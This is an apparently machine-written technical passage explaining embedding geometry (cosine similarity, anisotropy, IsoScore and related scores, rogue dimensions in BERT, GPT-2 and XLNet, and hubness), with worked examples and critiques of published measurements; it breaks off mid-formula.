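# Anisotropy, hubness and distance concentration in embedding spaces

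## What embeddings, similarity scores and nearest neighbours are

An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a model assigns to a word, a text, an image or some other item. Models learn to place items with related meanings close together, so a program can compare two sentences by comparing their vectors. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that match a query. Researchers use them to cluster texts, follow changes in word meaning and study what a language model has learned. All of these uses depend on the assumption that a small angle or a short distance between two vectors indicates a real relation between the items.

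That assumption often holds well enough to be useful, but it can fail because of the geometry of the whole collection of vectors, regardless of what the two items mean. Four such failures are anisotropy, rogue dimensions, distance concentration and hubness.

### From a word or a text to a vector

The simplest way to represent a word as a vector is to count how often it occurs near other words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example using counts from Wikipedia. "Cherry" occurs 442 times near "pie", 8 times near "data" and twice near "computer", so its vector is (442, 8, 2). The vector for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670), and the vector for "information" is (5, 3982, 3325). A full table of these counts has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most entries are zero.

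Word2vec, a widely used program from 2013, learns much shorter vectors. It trains a small classifier to distinguish words that appear near a given word in text from words drawn at random. If "jam" appears beside "apricot" in a sentence, a training step moves the vector of "apricot" towards that of "jam" and away from that of a random word such as "matrix". After training, users keep the vectors and discard the classifier. Such vectors usually have between 50 and 1,000 coordinates, and individual coordinates have no clear meaning. They are called *static word vectors* because each word has exactly one, whatever sentence it appears in, so "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the computer device share a vector.

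A *contextual embedding* is a vector for one occurrence of a word, and it depends on other words in the sentence. Models such as BERT and GPT-2 split a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), look up a starting vector for each, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from other tokens in the sentence to every token's vector. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gives the example of "dog" in a sentence about a panda dog running on the road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off his back. If a model produces different vectors for the two occurrences, it has used the context. Ethayarajh counts the starting vectors, which contain no context yet, as layer 0. The base version of BERT has twelve further layers, so one occurrence of "dog" has thirteen vectors. Their geometry can differ quite a lot between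 layers, so a claim about "BERT's embeddings" is incomplete without the layer. *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, also describes the practice of averaging the last four layers, which gives yet another set of vectors.

Comparing whole texts requires a single vector for each text, usually obtained by *pooling* the vectors of its tokens. Mean pooling averages them all. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lists the text embedding models Sentence-BERT, SimCSE, E5 and BGE among those that use it. Other models use the vector of a single token, either a special summary token at the beginning, as in BERT, or a marker at the end, a method that *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) covers alongside mean pooling. Training normally fixes a model's pooling method, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes, and using a different one can harm the result.

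*EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-layer Google network that turns a text into one vector of 768 numbers per token. The model averages these vectors, then maps the average linearly to 3,072 numbers and linearly back to 768. The result is the text's embedding. Image networks likewise produce one vector per image, and everything below also applies to those vectors.

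A language model also has a set of vectors at its output, stored as the rows of the *unembedding matrix*, with one row for each item in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model compares the final-layer vector at the current position with each row to produce a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Many models use the same matrix for the starting vectors at layer 0. The rows are static, like word2vec's vectors, but they are learned from a different training task. Findings about them may not apply to the same model's contextual embeddings.

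### Dot product, cosine and distance

The *dot product* of two vectors u and v multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

where d is the number of coordinates, also called the dimension. The length of a vector, written |u|, is the square root of its dot product with itself. Long vectors produce large dot products, and in tables of counts the frequent words have the long vectors, so a raw dot product favours frequent words. *Cosine similarity* removes this by dividing by both lengths:

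cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the count vectors above, Jurafsky and Martin get 0.018 for "cherry" and "information" and 0.996 for "digital" and "information". A vector scaled to length one is called a *unit vector*. The dot product of two unit vectors equals their cosine, because the scaling has already divided each vector by its length.

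*Euclidean distance* is the ordinary straight-line distance, the length of the difference u − v. Expanding its square gives

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2 u · v

If both vectors have length one, the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2 cos(u, v). A higher cosine then always means a shorter distance, so both measures rank a collection in the same order by closeness to a query. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45, and a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) illustrates this with a circle of radius one. Two unit vectors at an angle θ end at two points on the circle. The length of the chord between them is the Euclidean distance, and 1 − cos θ is half the square of that distance.

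Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank neighbours differently when the vectors don't have unit length. For the query (1, 0), cosine similarity ranks (10, 0) above (1, 1) because (10, 0) points in the same direction as the query. Euclidean distance ranks (1, 1) first because it is one unit from the query, while (10, 0) is nine units away. This problem arises in practice after corrections to unit vectors, such as subtracting their mean, because the resulting vectors have unequal lengths. The two measures agree again only after the vectors are rescaled to unit length.

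People often call 1 − cos(u, v) the "cosine distance", but the name is a little misleading. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) points out that it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.29 for each 45-degree step but 1 for the direct step from 0 to 90 degrees. The angle itself obeys the rule. This doesn't matter for sorting neighbours, but it is a mistake to add or average cosine distances as if they were lengths.

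The *k nearest neighbours* of an item are the k other items with the highest cosine or the shortest distance to it. To find them, one computes the score against every other item and keeps the k best. In one set of GloVe vectors (another kind of static word vector), the seven nearest neighbours of "frog" are "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus". All are sensible neighbours, and the four Latin names refer to groups of frogs. The relation need not be mutual. Among three points on a line at 0, 2 and 3, the nearest neighbour of the point at 0 is the point at 2, whose own nearest neighbour is the point at 3. A point's *k-occurrence* is the number of other points' neighbour lists it appears on. It can therefore differ widely from point to point, even though every list has the same length.

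### The shape of a whole collection

Most problems with similarity scores come from the collection of vectors as a whole, and terms from statistics describe its shape. The *mean vector* is the average of all the vectors, taken coordinate by coordinate, and is the centre of the cloud of points. The *covariance matrix* is a square table that records how the points spread around that centre. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, which is the average squared deviation from the mean. The entry in row i and column j holds the average product of the deviations in coordinates i and j, which is positive if the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

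A cloud of points in a plane might form an ellipse centred at (20, 0), with its long axis running from lower left to upper right. If each coordinate has variance 5 and the covariance between them is 4, the covariance matrix has 5s on the diagonal and 4s off it. Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is the same direction stretched ninefold. Multiplying it by (1, −1) leaves the vector unchanged. The eigenvectors of a matrix are the directions it only stretches, and the stretching factors are its *eigenvalues*, here 9 and 1. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue is also the variance of the points along its eigenvector. The *principal components* are these directions in order of decreasing variance, so the first is the long axis of the ellipse, which has nine tenths of the total variance.

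The cosine between two points in this cloud depends on whether it is measured from the origin or from the cloud's centre. Two points at opposite ends of the ellipse, each two standard deviations from the centre along the long axis, lie at roughly (24.2, 4.2) and (15.8, −4.2). They are about as far apart as two points in this cloud can be, yet their cosine is 0.91 because both point away from the origin in nearly the direction of the centre. Subtracting the mean vector from both changes the cosine to −1 but leaves the Euclidean distance between them the same, since both points move by the same amount in the same direction.

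Subtracting the mean centres the cloud on the origin, but its points still lie mostly along one diagonal, and pairs on the same side of the centre still tend to get high cosines. An offset from the origin and unequal variances are therefore separate sources of unevenness, and correcting one does not correct the other.

The ellipse has a leading principal component but no dominant coordinate. Both coordinates have variance 5, yet most of the spread lies along a single direction. In a different cloud, if one coordinate had a far larger variance than the others, the first principal component would lie almost exactly along that coordinate's axis.

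A cloud of vectors with 768 coordinates cannot be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same. The covariance matrix has 768 rows, 768 columns and 768 eigenvalues. The mean and the covariance matrix depend on the sample as well as the model, so news articles and medical records can give different values for the same model. A small sample also makes the cloud look flatter than it is. With any model, a sample of 500 vectors gives at least 269 eigenvalues of exactly zero, because 500 points can spread over at most 499 directions around their mean.

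### Yardsticks for meaning

Geometry alone cannot settle whether a similarity score is any good. That takes an outside standard, usually a human judgement.

Embeddings of single words are usually tested against lists of word pairs rated by people. WordSim-353 has 353 pairs of nouns rated from 0 to 10, with "plane" and "car" at 5.77. SimLex-999 uses the same scale but a stricter sense of similarity, in which a cup is similar to a mug but only related to coffee. Its ratings run from 0.3 for "hole" and "agreement" to 9.8 for "vanish" and "disappear". Because the two lists measure different things, a set of embeddings can do well on one and poorly on the other without any geometrical fault.

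*Semantic textual similarity* (STS) sets do the same for sentences. Each item is a pair of sentences with a human score for how close they are in meaning. *Labelled retrieval* sets consist of queries, a collection of documents, and a record of which documents are relevant to each query. The system ranks the documents by similarity to the query, and the evaluator checks how near the top the relevant ones are, for example by calculating what share of them are in the first ten. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which Schechter Vera and colleagues used to evaluate EmbeddingGemma, combines both kinds of set with clustering, classification and other tasks. Its multilingual edition has over 100 tasks and covers more than 250 languages.

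Word ratings and STS scores need a way to compare two columns of numbers on different scales, and the usual choice is *Spearman correlation*. One replaces the human scores by their ranks, does the same with the model's cosines, and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. The result is 1 if the orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Five SimLex pairs will do as an example:

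| Pair | Human rating | Invented cosine |
|---|---|---|
| vanish, disappear | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| belief, impression | 5.95 | 0.97 |
| muscle, bone | 3.65 | 0.96 |
| modest, flexible | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| hole, agreement | 0.3 | 0.94 |

The Spearman correlation is 1, even though every cosine is above 0.9 and reading 0.94 as "nearly synonymous" would badly misjudge how close "hole" and "agreement" are in meaning. Swapping the cosines of the second and third pairs would lower the correlation to 0.9. A good Spearman score is therefore evidence that the similarities are in the right order, but it doesn't justify reading a cosine as an absolute measure of shared meaning or setting a fixed cut-off such as 0.8.

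Retrieval tests only how documents rank within each query, whereas STS compares scores across many different pairs. If all the cosines for one query rise by the same amount, its ranking doesn't change, but the STS result could get worse. However, an STS set contains only the pairs that somebody chose to rate, so it can miss a document that wrongly appears in hundreds of neighbour lists. A retrieval test over the full collection might catch it.

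### The four effects and the order of work

*Anisotropy* means that vectors are spread unevenly over directions, either because they share an offset or because their variance differs between directions. When the offset is large, the vectors lie in what Ethayarajh describes as a narrow cone, and even unrelated items have a high cosine similarity.

A *rogue dimension* is a single coordinate whose large mean or variance dominates cosine similarity or distance. Both measures add up contributions from all the coordinates, so one very large contribution can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. The term comes from *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021).

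*Distance concentration* means that distances vary less, relative to their mean, as the dimension grows. When the nearest and farthest items are almost equally far from a query, a little noise can change which of them ranks first.

*Hubness* is a lopsided distribution of k-occurrences, in which a few items, the hubs, appear on very many neighbour lists while others, the antihubs, appear on none. A search system with strong hubs keeps returning the same few documents for queries that have little in common.

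*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* notes that hubness and distance concentration also affect cosine similarity, so switching to it from Euclidean distance does not avoid either problem.

An analyst can first measure the cosine similarity between random pairs of embeddings and check whether a few coordinates account for it. The next step is to examine the distances, and then the neighbour counts, which can be uneven even when the average cosine looks normal. The analyst should identify the cause before choosing a correction, because subtracting a mean, rescaling a coordinate and adjusting neighbour lists fix different problems. The last step is to check the corrected similarities against human ratings or labelled queries, since a transformation can spread embeddings evenly in all directions and still remove the differences that carried meaning.

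## Measuring how unevenly the vectors point

### The average cosine of random pairs

The usual first test for anisotropy is to average the cosines of randomly chosen pairs of items. Most random pairs have little in common, so if the average is high, something other than meaning is raising it. The average can be computed from the mean of the unit-normalized vectors, without computing each pair's cosine.

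Scale each of N vectors to length one, and let u be the mean of the scaled vectors. Their sum is Nu, with squared length N²|u|². Multiplying the sum by itself term by term gives N products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) products of two different vectors, each of which is a cosine. If A is the average cosine, then

N²|u|² = N + N(N − 1)A

A = (N|u|² − 1) / (N − 1)

In a large sample A is almost exactly |u|². With 1,000 vectors and |u|² = 0.5, for example, it is 0.4995.

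The average cosine therefore depends only on the length of u, the offset that the unit vectors share. It doesn't measure unequal variances. Vectors in an elliptical cloud centred on the origin, with nine tenths of the variance along one axis, have an average cosine of about 0, because the positive cosines of pairs on the same side cancel the negative cosines of pairs on opposite sides.

Judging an observed value requires knowing the value for vectors with no structure. If the d coordinates of each vector are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and equal variances, every direction is equally likely, so the mean cosine is 0. To find the spread, we can rotate the axes so that one vector of a pair lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector after it is scaled to length 1. The squares of the scaled vector's d coordinates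 add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.036 at d = 768 and 0.018 at d = 3,072.

Suppose every embedding in a 768-dimensional collection is the sum of a fixed offset, equal to 2 in each coordinate, and random noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. The offset has squared length 4 × 768 = 3,072, and the noise has squared length of about 768. Noise vectors are nearly at right angles to the offset and to one another, so the dot product of two embeddings is about 3,072 and the squared length of each is about 3,840. Their cosine is therefore about 3,072/3,840 = 0.8, and nearly all pairs fall between 0.77 and 0.83. An offset of the same length confined to a single coordinate would give the same average cosine.

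The noise in this example is perfectly even in every direction around the centre of the cloud. Measured from the origin, though, the vectors all lie in a cone, about 27 degrees from the offset.

### Scores that respond to variance

Other scores take the variances into account, and they differ in how they treat the mean. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, used a function from earlier work by Arora and colleagues. For a direction c of length one, it adds up an exponential over all N vectors v:

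Z(c) = Σ exp(c · v)

If the vectors are spread evenly, Z(c) is nearly the same in every direction c. The *partition-function ratio* is the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest, so it is 1 when the spread is perfectly even and close to 0 when it is very uneven. Because it is impossible to check every direction, Mu and Viswanath tried only the eigenvectors of VᵀV, where V is the matrix whose rows are the uncentred vectors.

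In the expansion of the exponential, the first term that depends on direction is N times the dot product of c with the mean vector, and the next is half the sum of (c · v)². The ratio therefore combines the effects of the mean's offset from the origin and the variances. It also depends on the lengths of the vectors. For a centred Gaussian cloud, it equals exp(−(λ₁ − λ_d)/2), where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. A two-dimensional cloud with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has a ratio of 0.018, but shrinking it to eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 raises the ratio to 0.45 without changing its shape.

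Mu and Viswanath found ratios of 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe, which rose to 0.95 and 0.6 after they removed the mean and two or three leading directions. The GloVe vectors had an average length of 8.30, against 2.04 for word2vec, which may explain some of the gap between the ratios. The two models differed less in the relative length of the mean vector, which was 34% of the average vector length in word2vec and 38% in GloVe. If all the vectors had equal lengths, these figures would imply average cosines of roughly 0.12 and 0.14.

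Scores based on the covariance matrix ignore the mean altogether. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance that belongs to the i-th eigenvalue. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

effective dimension D = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Effective rank and effective dimension both equal d if every direction has the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Effective dimension is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and it gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues than effective rank does. For the ellipse with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the effective rank is 1.38 and the effective dimension is 1.22. Some papers compute effective rank from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues and give a larger number. A reported effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

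Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a score between 0 and 1. Their procedure rotates the data onto its principal components, lists the variances, rescales that list to length √d, and measures its distance from a list of d ones. It divides the distance by the largest possible value, √(2(d − √d)), to get a defect δ, and then converts δ into the score. The algebra simplifies a good deal. The squared distance is 2d − 2√(dD), so d − δ²(d − √d) equals √(dD), and the remaining steps give

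IsoScore = (D − 1) / (d − 1)

IsoScore is the effective dimension rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If five of nine dimensions have equal variance and the other four have none, the score is (5 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.5.

The scores disagree most clearly on artificial clouds. Besides the noise with and without an offset, the table includes two equally large clusters on opposite sides of the origin. Each has the same even noise around a centre at squared distance 768 from the origin. The cosine is about 0.5 between two members of the same cluster and about −0.5 between members of different clusters. All values are for a very large sample in 768 dimensions, and the ratio uses the eigenvector shortcut.

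| Cloud | Average cosine | Partition-function ratio | Effective rank | Effective dimension | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even noise | 0 | 1 | 768 | 768 | 1 |
| Even noise plus offset | 0.80 | about 10⁻²⁴ | 768 | 768 | 1 |
| Two clusters | 0 | about 2 × 10⁻¹² | 55 | 4 | 0.004 |

The average cosine detects only the offset, while IsoScore, effective rank and effective dimension detect only the clusters. The ratio responds to both but does not distinguish between them, and its extreme values reflect the lengths of the vectors. Scaling the vectors in the offset cloud to unit length raises its ratio from about 10⁻²⁴ to 0.41 without changing any cosine.

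Rudman and colleagues define isotropy as a property of the covariance matrix alone and conclude that the average cosine does not measure it, which is correct under their definition. But anyone who ranks documents by raw cosine, or applies a cut-off to it, is using values that include the offset, and IsoScore can be perfect even when every cosine is near 0.8. It seems better to measure the two kinds of unevenness separately than to argue over which one to call anisotropy.

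Tests by Rudman and colleagues show that the average cosine can be a very poor measure of how evenly variance is spread. They drew 100,000 points from a centred two-dimensional Gaussian with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, then rotated the cloud. IsoScore stayed at 0.216. One minus the average cosine, which would be 1 for a perfectly even cloud, was between 0.97 and 0.99. The partition-function ratio varied between 0.45 and 0.67, which Rudman and colleagues attribute to the eigenvector shortcut. That explanation is doubtful, because rotating a cloud rotates its eigenvectors with it and leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the ratio should be about 0.45 in every orientation. Directions 30 degrees away from the true eigenvectors would give 0.67, so the fault may be in the calculation.

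A low IsoScore is not necessarily a defect either. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that strict isotropy, as IsoScore measures it, rules out clusters and so conflicts with linear classification. The two-cluster cloud scores 0.004 entirely because of a distinction that a user might want to keep. The conflict is real when there are only a few clusters, but clusters placed symmetrically at both ends of every axis would leave the covariance even. In 768 dimensions, that takes 1,536 clusters.

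### BERT, GPT-2 and the narrow cone

The claim that contextual embeddings lie in a narrow cone comes largely from the average cosine similarity between vectors. Ethayarajh measured this in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent network with two hidden layers. He fed the models sentences from the 2012 to 2016 STS datasets, left out words that occurred in fewer than five different contexts, and sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random for each layer.

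In GPT-2, the average cosine was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also had higher values in their upper layers, although BERT's value was much higher in its second-to-last layer than in its last. ELMo's input layer, which builds vectors from spelling without any context, was the only layer with an average near 0.

He used these figures as a baseline for his other measurements, including self-similarity, the average cosine between occurrences of the same word in different sentences. If random words average 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that two uses of one word are less alike than two unrelated words. He therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from the self-similarity in that layer. After this adjustment, self-similarity fell towards the upper layers of all three models, and words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some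 of the lowest values. Words in the same sentence were more alike than random words in every layer of BERT, but no more alike than random words in GPT-2.

Subtraction has a weakness that matters in just the cases where the baseline is high. If random pairs average 0.99, the adjusted value cannot exceed 0.01, however alike the occurrences are. Ethayarajh describes GPT-2's last layer as almost maximally context-specific because its adjusted self-similarity is near 0, but with a baseline close to 1 it could hardly have been anything else. In the offset example there is a better correction. If b is the baseline and all the noise vectors have equal length, then

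cosine of two embeddings = b + (1 − b) × cosine of their noise

If the baseline b is 0.8, two items whose noise has a cosine of 0.5 have a raw cosine of 0.9. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.1, and dividing that by 1 − b recovers 0.5. Real embeddings fit this model only roughly, but the division at least puts layers with different baselines on the same scale.

Later measurements only partly agree. Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, compared BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and ELECTRA, all with twelve layers and 768 dimensions, on texts annotated for word senses. GPT-2 and XLNet had much higher average cosines than BERT and ELECTRA. BERT's average rose steadily from layer to layer, without the drop at the end that Ethayarajh saw. The two studies used different texts and selected words differently, which may be enough to explain this discrepancy.

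ELECTRA's low average was misleading, because a plot of its first two principal components showed dense, well-separated groups of vectors, much like the two-cluster cloud above. Bihani and Rayz also measured variance directly and found that the first ten principal components accounted for 17–24% of it in BERT and up to 97% in GPT-2. In XLNet's last layer, a single component accounted for 66.1%, so the effective dimension is at most 1/0.661², or about 2.3 out of 768.

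Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the embeddings of models such as BERT. They argued that isotropy exists at this local level even though the space as a whole is strongly anisotropic. The two-cluster cloud shows how both can be true, since it is uneven as a whole but has even noise around each centre. Evidence of local evenness has to come from the covariance of each cluster, because the average cosine within a centred cluster is near 0 for almost any shape. Centring removes the offset that the average measures.

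Rudman and colleagues repeated measurements from Cai and colleagues on Wikipedia text, using GPT, GPT-2, BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. Every layer of every model had an IsoScore below 0.18, which corresponds to an effective dimension below 140 out of 768. Later layers had seemed less even than earlier ones when measured by average cosine, but IsoScore did not decline significantly with depth. The two measures can differ because a growing shared offset raises the average cosine but does not change IsoScore.

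They also found much lower average cosines than earlier studies had, and attributed the difference to sampling noise, since they used 250,000 pairs and others had used as few as 1,000. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1, and the average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most 0.032. Noise therefore cannot explain a gap of several tenths, which must come from something else, such as the text, the choice of tokens or the version of the model.

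### Measurements from 2026

Some models newer than those of 2019 also have very high average cosines. Mamba is a language model that reads a text in order and updates a fixed-size internal state at each token. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) tested whether a 130-million-parameter Mamba's state at the end of a sentence could serve as that sentence's embedding. Over 1,000 random pairs of sentences, the raw states had an average cosine of 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 0.000044, so the typical angle between two states was less than one degree. The state for a sentence about a cat on a mat began −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0032, and the state for one about quantum entanglement began −0.0024, 0.0045, −0.0033.

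An average cosine of 0.9999 means that the offset is enormous compared with the variation around it, but it doesn't measure what information that variation contains. Wagh and Singh conclude that a classifier receives practically the same input for every sentence. On CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, their classifier put all 1,043 validation sentences in one class. But on SST-2, a two-class test of sentiment, a classifier using the same kind of state reached 79.0% accuracy, which would be impossible if the states held no usable differences.

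Their figures for mean-pooled outputs are harder to interpret. The average is 0.453 over ten sentences on unrelated topics and 0.9966 over 1,500 sentence pairs from the STS-B benchmark. People chose the STS-B pairs for rating rather than at random, so the average for those pairs should be somewhat higher, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The two calculations probably differed in some step. The mean-pooled figure is weak evidence until someone repeats the measurement on a larger random sample. On the same STS-B pairs, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, had an average of 0.9839 and a Spearman correlation of 0.650 with human ratings, so its cosines still ranked the pairs fairly well despite the high average.

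*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) examines only the input tables of six recent language models, which hold the static vectors at layer 0. It reports that GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. That figure compares the lengths of the raw mean vectors, and comparing average cosines gives a very different result.

| Model | Dimensions | Length of mean vector | Average cosine |
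|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2,880 | 21.99 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 2.18 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1,152 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 7,168 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

GPT-OSS-120B has the longest mean vector but only the fourth-highest average cosine, most likely because its vectors are long. If all the vectors in a table had similar lengths, the identity would put that length at about 21.99/√0.05, or 98, for GPT-OSS-120B and at about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B. Multiplying every vector in a table by 100 multiplies the mean by 100 but does not change the cosines, so the factor of 60 does not measure how unevenly the vectors point. SmolLM2, the smallest of the six models, is the outlier by average cosine. None of these figures is comparable with Ethayarajh's 0.6 for GPT-2, which describes contextual embeddings in the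 middle of a network.

The partition-function ratio is also still in use. In *SemPA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report ratios of 0.43 for mean-pooled sentence embeddings from LLaMA2-7B and 0.41 for those from LLaMA3-8B. When they fine-tuned the models to prefer paraphrases to contradictions and took the embedding from the last token of a prompt instead, the ratios rose to 0.49 and 0.53. A ratio of 0.4 can indicate strong unevenness, because even identical unit vectors score 0.37 with the eigenvector shortcut. If the embeddings had unit length, ratios of 0.43 and 0.41 would imply average cosines of very roughly 0.7 and 0.8.

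### Which scores to report, and from how many vectors

A useful report starts with the average cosine, the standard deviation of the cosine over pairs, and, for comparison, the standard deviation for random vectors, 1/√d. The identity gives the average over all pairs from one pass through the data. For N independently sampled items, the standard error of the average is at most about 1/√N, which is 0.03 for 1,000 vectors and 0.01 for 10,000, and it is usually much smaller. This bound does not apply to a thousand tokens taken from twenty documents, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

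The second figure is the squared length of the raw mean vector divided by the average squared length of the vectors. In the offset example it is 3,072/3,840 = 0.8, the same as the average cosine. Dividing by the average squared length removes the effect of scale that distorts the comparison involving GPT-OSS-120B. If the two figures differ by much, a minority of very long vectors is probably skewing the raw mean, and the distribution of lengths is worth checking.

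For the variances, the effective dimension and the share of the first principal component are enough in most cases. IsoScore adds nothing to the effective dimension for a single model, but it is convenient for comparing models of different widths. These scores need larger samples. For Gaussian data, the effective dimension D′ that one finds in a sample of N vectors is related to the true value D by approximately

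1/D′ = 1/D + 1/N

Perfectly even noise in 768 dimensions would appear to have an effective dimension of 434 with 1,000 vectors, 713 with 10,000 and 762 with 100,000. If the true effective dimension is 20, 1,000 vectors already give 19.6. Rudman and colleagues advise using orders of magnitude more points than dimensions. This is sound advice when the cloud may be nearly even, but fewer points are enough when a few directions dominate. Real embeddings are not Gaussian, so computing the score on two halves of the sample is a useful check of its stability.

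The partition-function ratio is mainly useful for comparison with papers that report it, such as *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021). Anyone who quotes it should say whether the vectors had unit length.

These scores depend on the layer, the pooling method and the texts, and they can also depend on the prompt in models that take an instruction along with the text. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that the isotropy of recent models' embeddings varies with the task. An analyst should therefore sample from the collection that the application will search, using the application's prompt. If the collection has known topics or languages, also computing the scores within each group can show whether a low effective dimension comes from the distance between groups or from the spread inside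 them.

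## Finding the few coordinates that dominate cosine similarity

An average cosine similarity of 0.8 can come from a small offset in every coordinate or a huge offset in one. The second case is easier to fix, because a user can rescale or delete that coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel devised a way to find these "rogue dimensions" using only the vectors.

### One term per coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum, so it splits into one term for each coordinate:

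cᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

The contribution of coordinate i, Cᵢ, is the average of cᵢ over many random pairs. These contributions add up to the average cosine A, so coordinate i's share is Cᵢ/A. If 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

As with the average cosine, there is no need to go through the pairs one by one. Let mᵢ be the mean of coordinate i over N unit-length vectors, and qᵢ the mean of its square. Over all pairs of different vectors,

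Cᵢ = (N mᵢ² − qᵢ) / (N − 1)

In a large sample this is almost exactly mᵢ². Like the average cosine, the contribution depends on the coordinate's mean and not on its variance.

Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet in inputs of 128 tokens, then drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. All four models have twelve layers and 768 coordinates. They also compared word2vec and GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates, where each coordinate's equal share of the cosine similarity would be 0.33%. The table gives the most anisotropic layer of each transformer, measured by average cosine similarity.

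| Model and layer | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.885 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.506 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.745 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.981 |
| word2vec | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0.130 |
| GloVe | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.104 |

In XLNet, one coordinate contributes 99.0% of the average cosine similarity in layer 10 and 99.6% in layer 11. GloVe's top three coordinates also contribute more than an equal share, but their 29.6% of an average cosine of 0.104 is only about 0.03.

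In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, it would make up 98.6% of a vector's squared length, and random pairs would have an average cosine of about 0.986. The measured average is 0.884, so the coordinate's share of the squared length must vary a good deal from token to token.

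### Deleting coordinates to see which pairs change

A coordinate with the same large value in every vector raises all the cosines but doesn't change their order much. A coordinate with mean zero and a huge variance adds nothing to the average cosine, yet it can determine which pairs are similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore added a second test, in which they deleted the k coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosines of the same pairs, and squared the Pearson correlation between the old and new values. An r² near 1 means that the remaining coordinates already determined which pairs were similar, while an r² near 0 means that the deleted coordinates did.

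Deleting one coordinate from BERT's layer 11 makes the cosine similarities between vectors almost unrelated to their original values (r² = 0.046). The same happens in XLNet's layer 12 (r² = 0.028), even though 767 coordinates remain in each case. Deleting five coordinates from GloVe and word2vec still leaves r² at 0.93 and 0.99, respectively.

Deleting a single coordinate may not reveal that a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity, so it helps to try several values of k, the number deleted. In GPT-2's layer 11, three coordinates each supply about 27% of the average cosine. Deleting one leaves r² at 0.967, but deleting all three lowers it to 0.352. The published figures for k = 3 and k = 5 match to three decimals in every layer of all four transformers. Two separate calculations are unlikely to agree that closely, so the k = 5 figures are best ignored.

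The contrast between a large mean and a large variance is also less clean than the reasoning behind the test implies. Suppose a coordinate has mean m and variance s², and u and v are independent. The product uᵢvᵢ then has variance

2m²s² + s⁴

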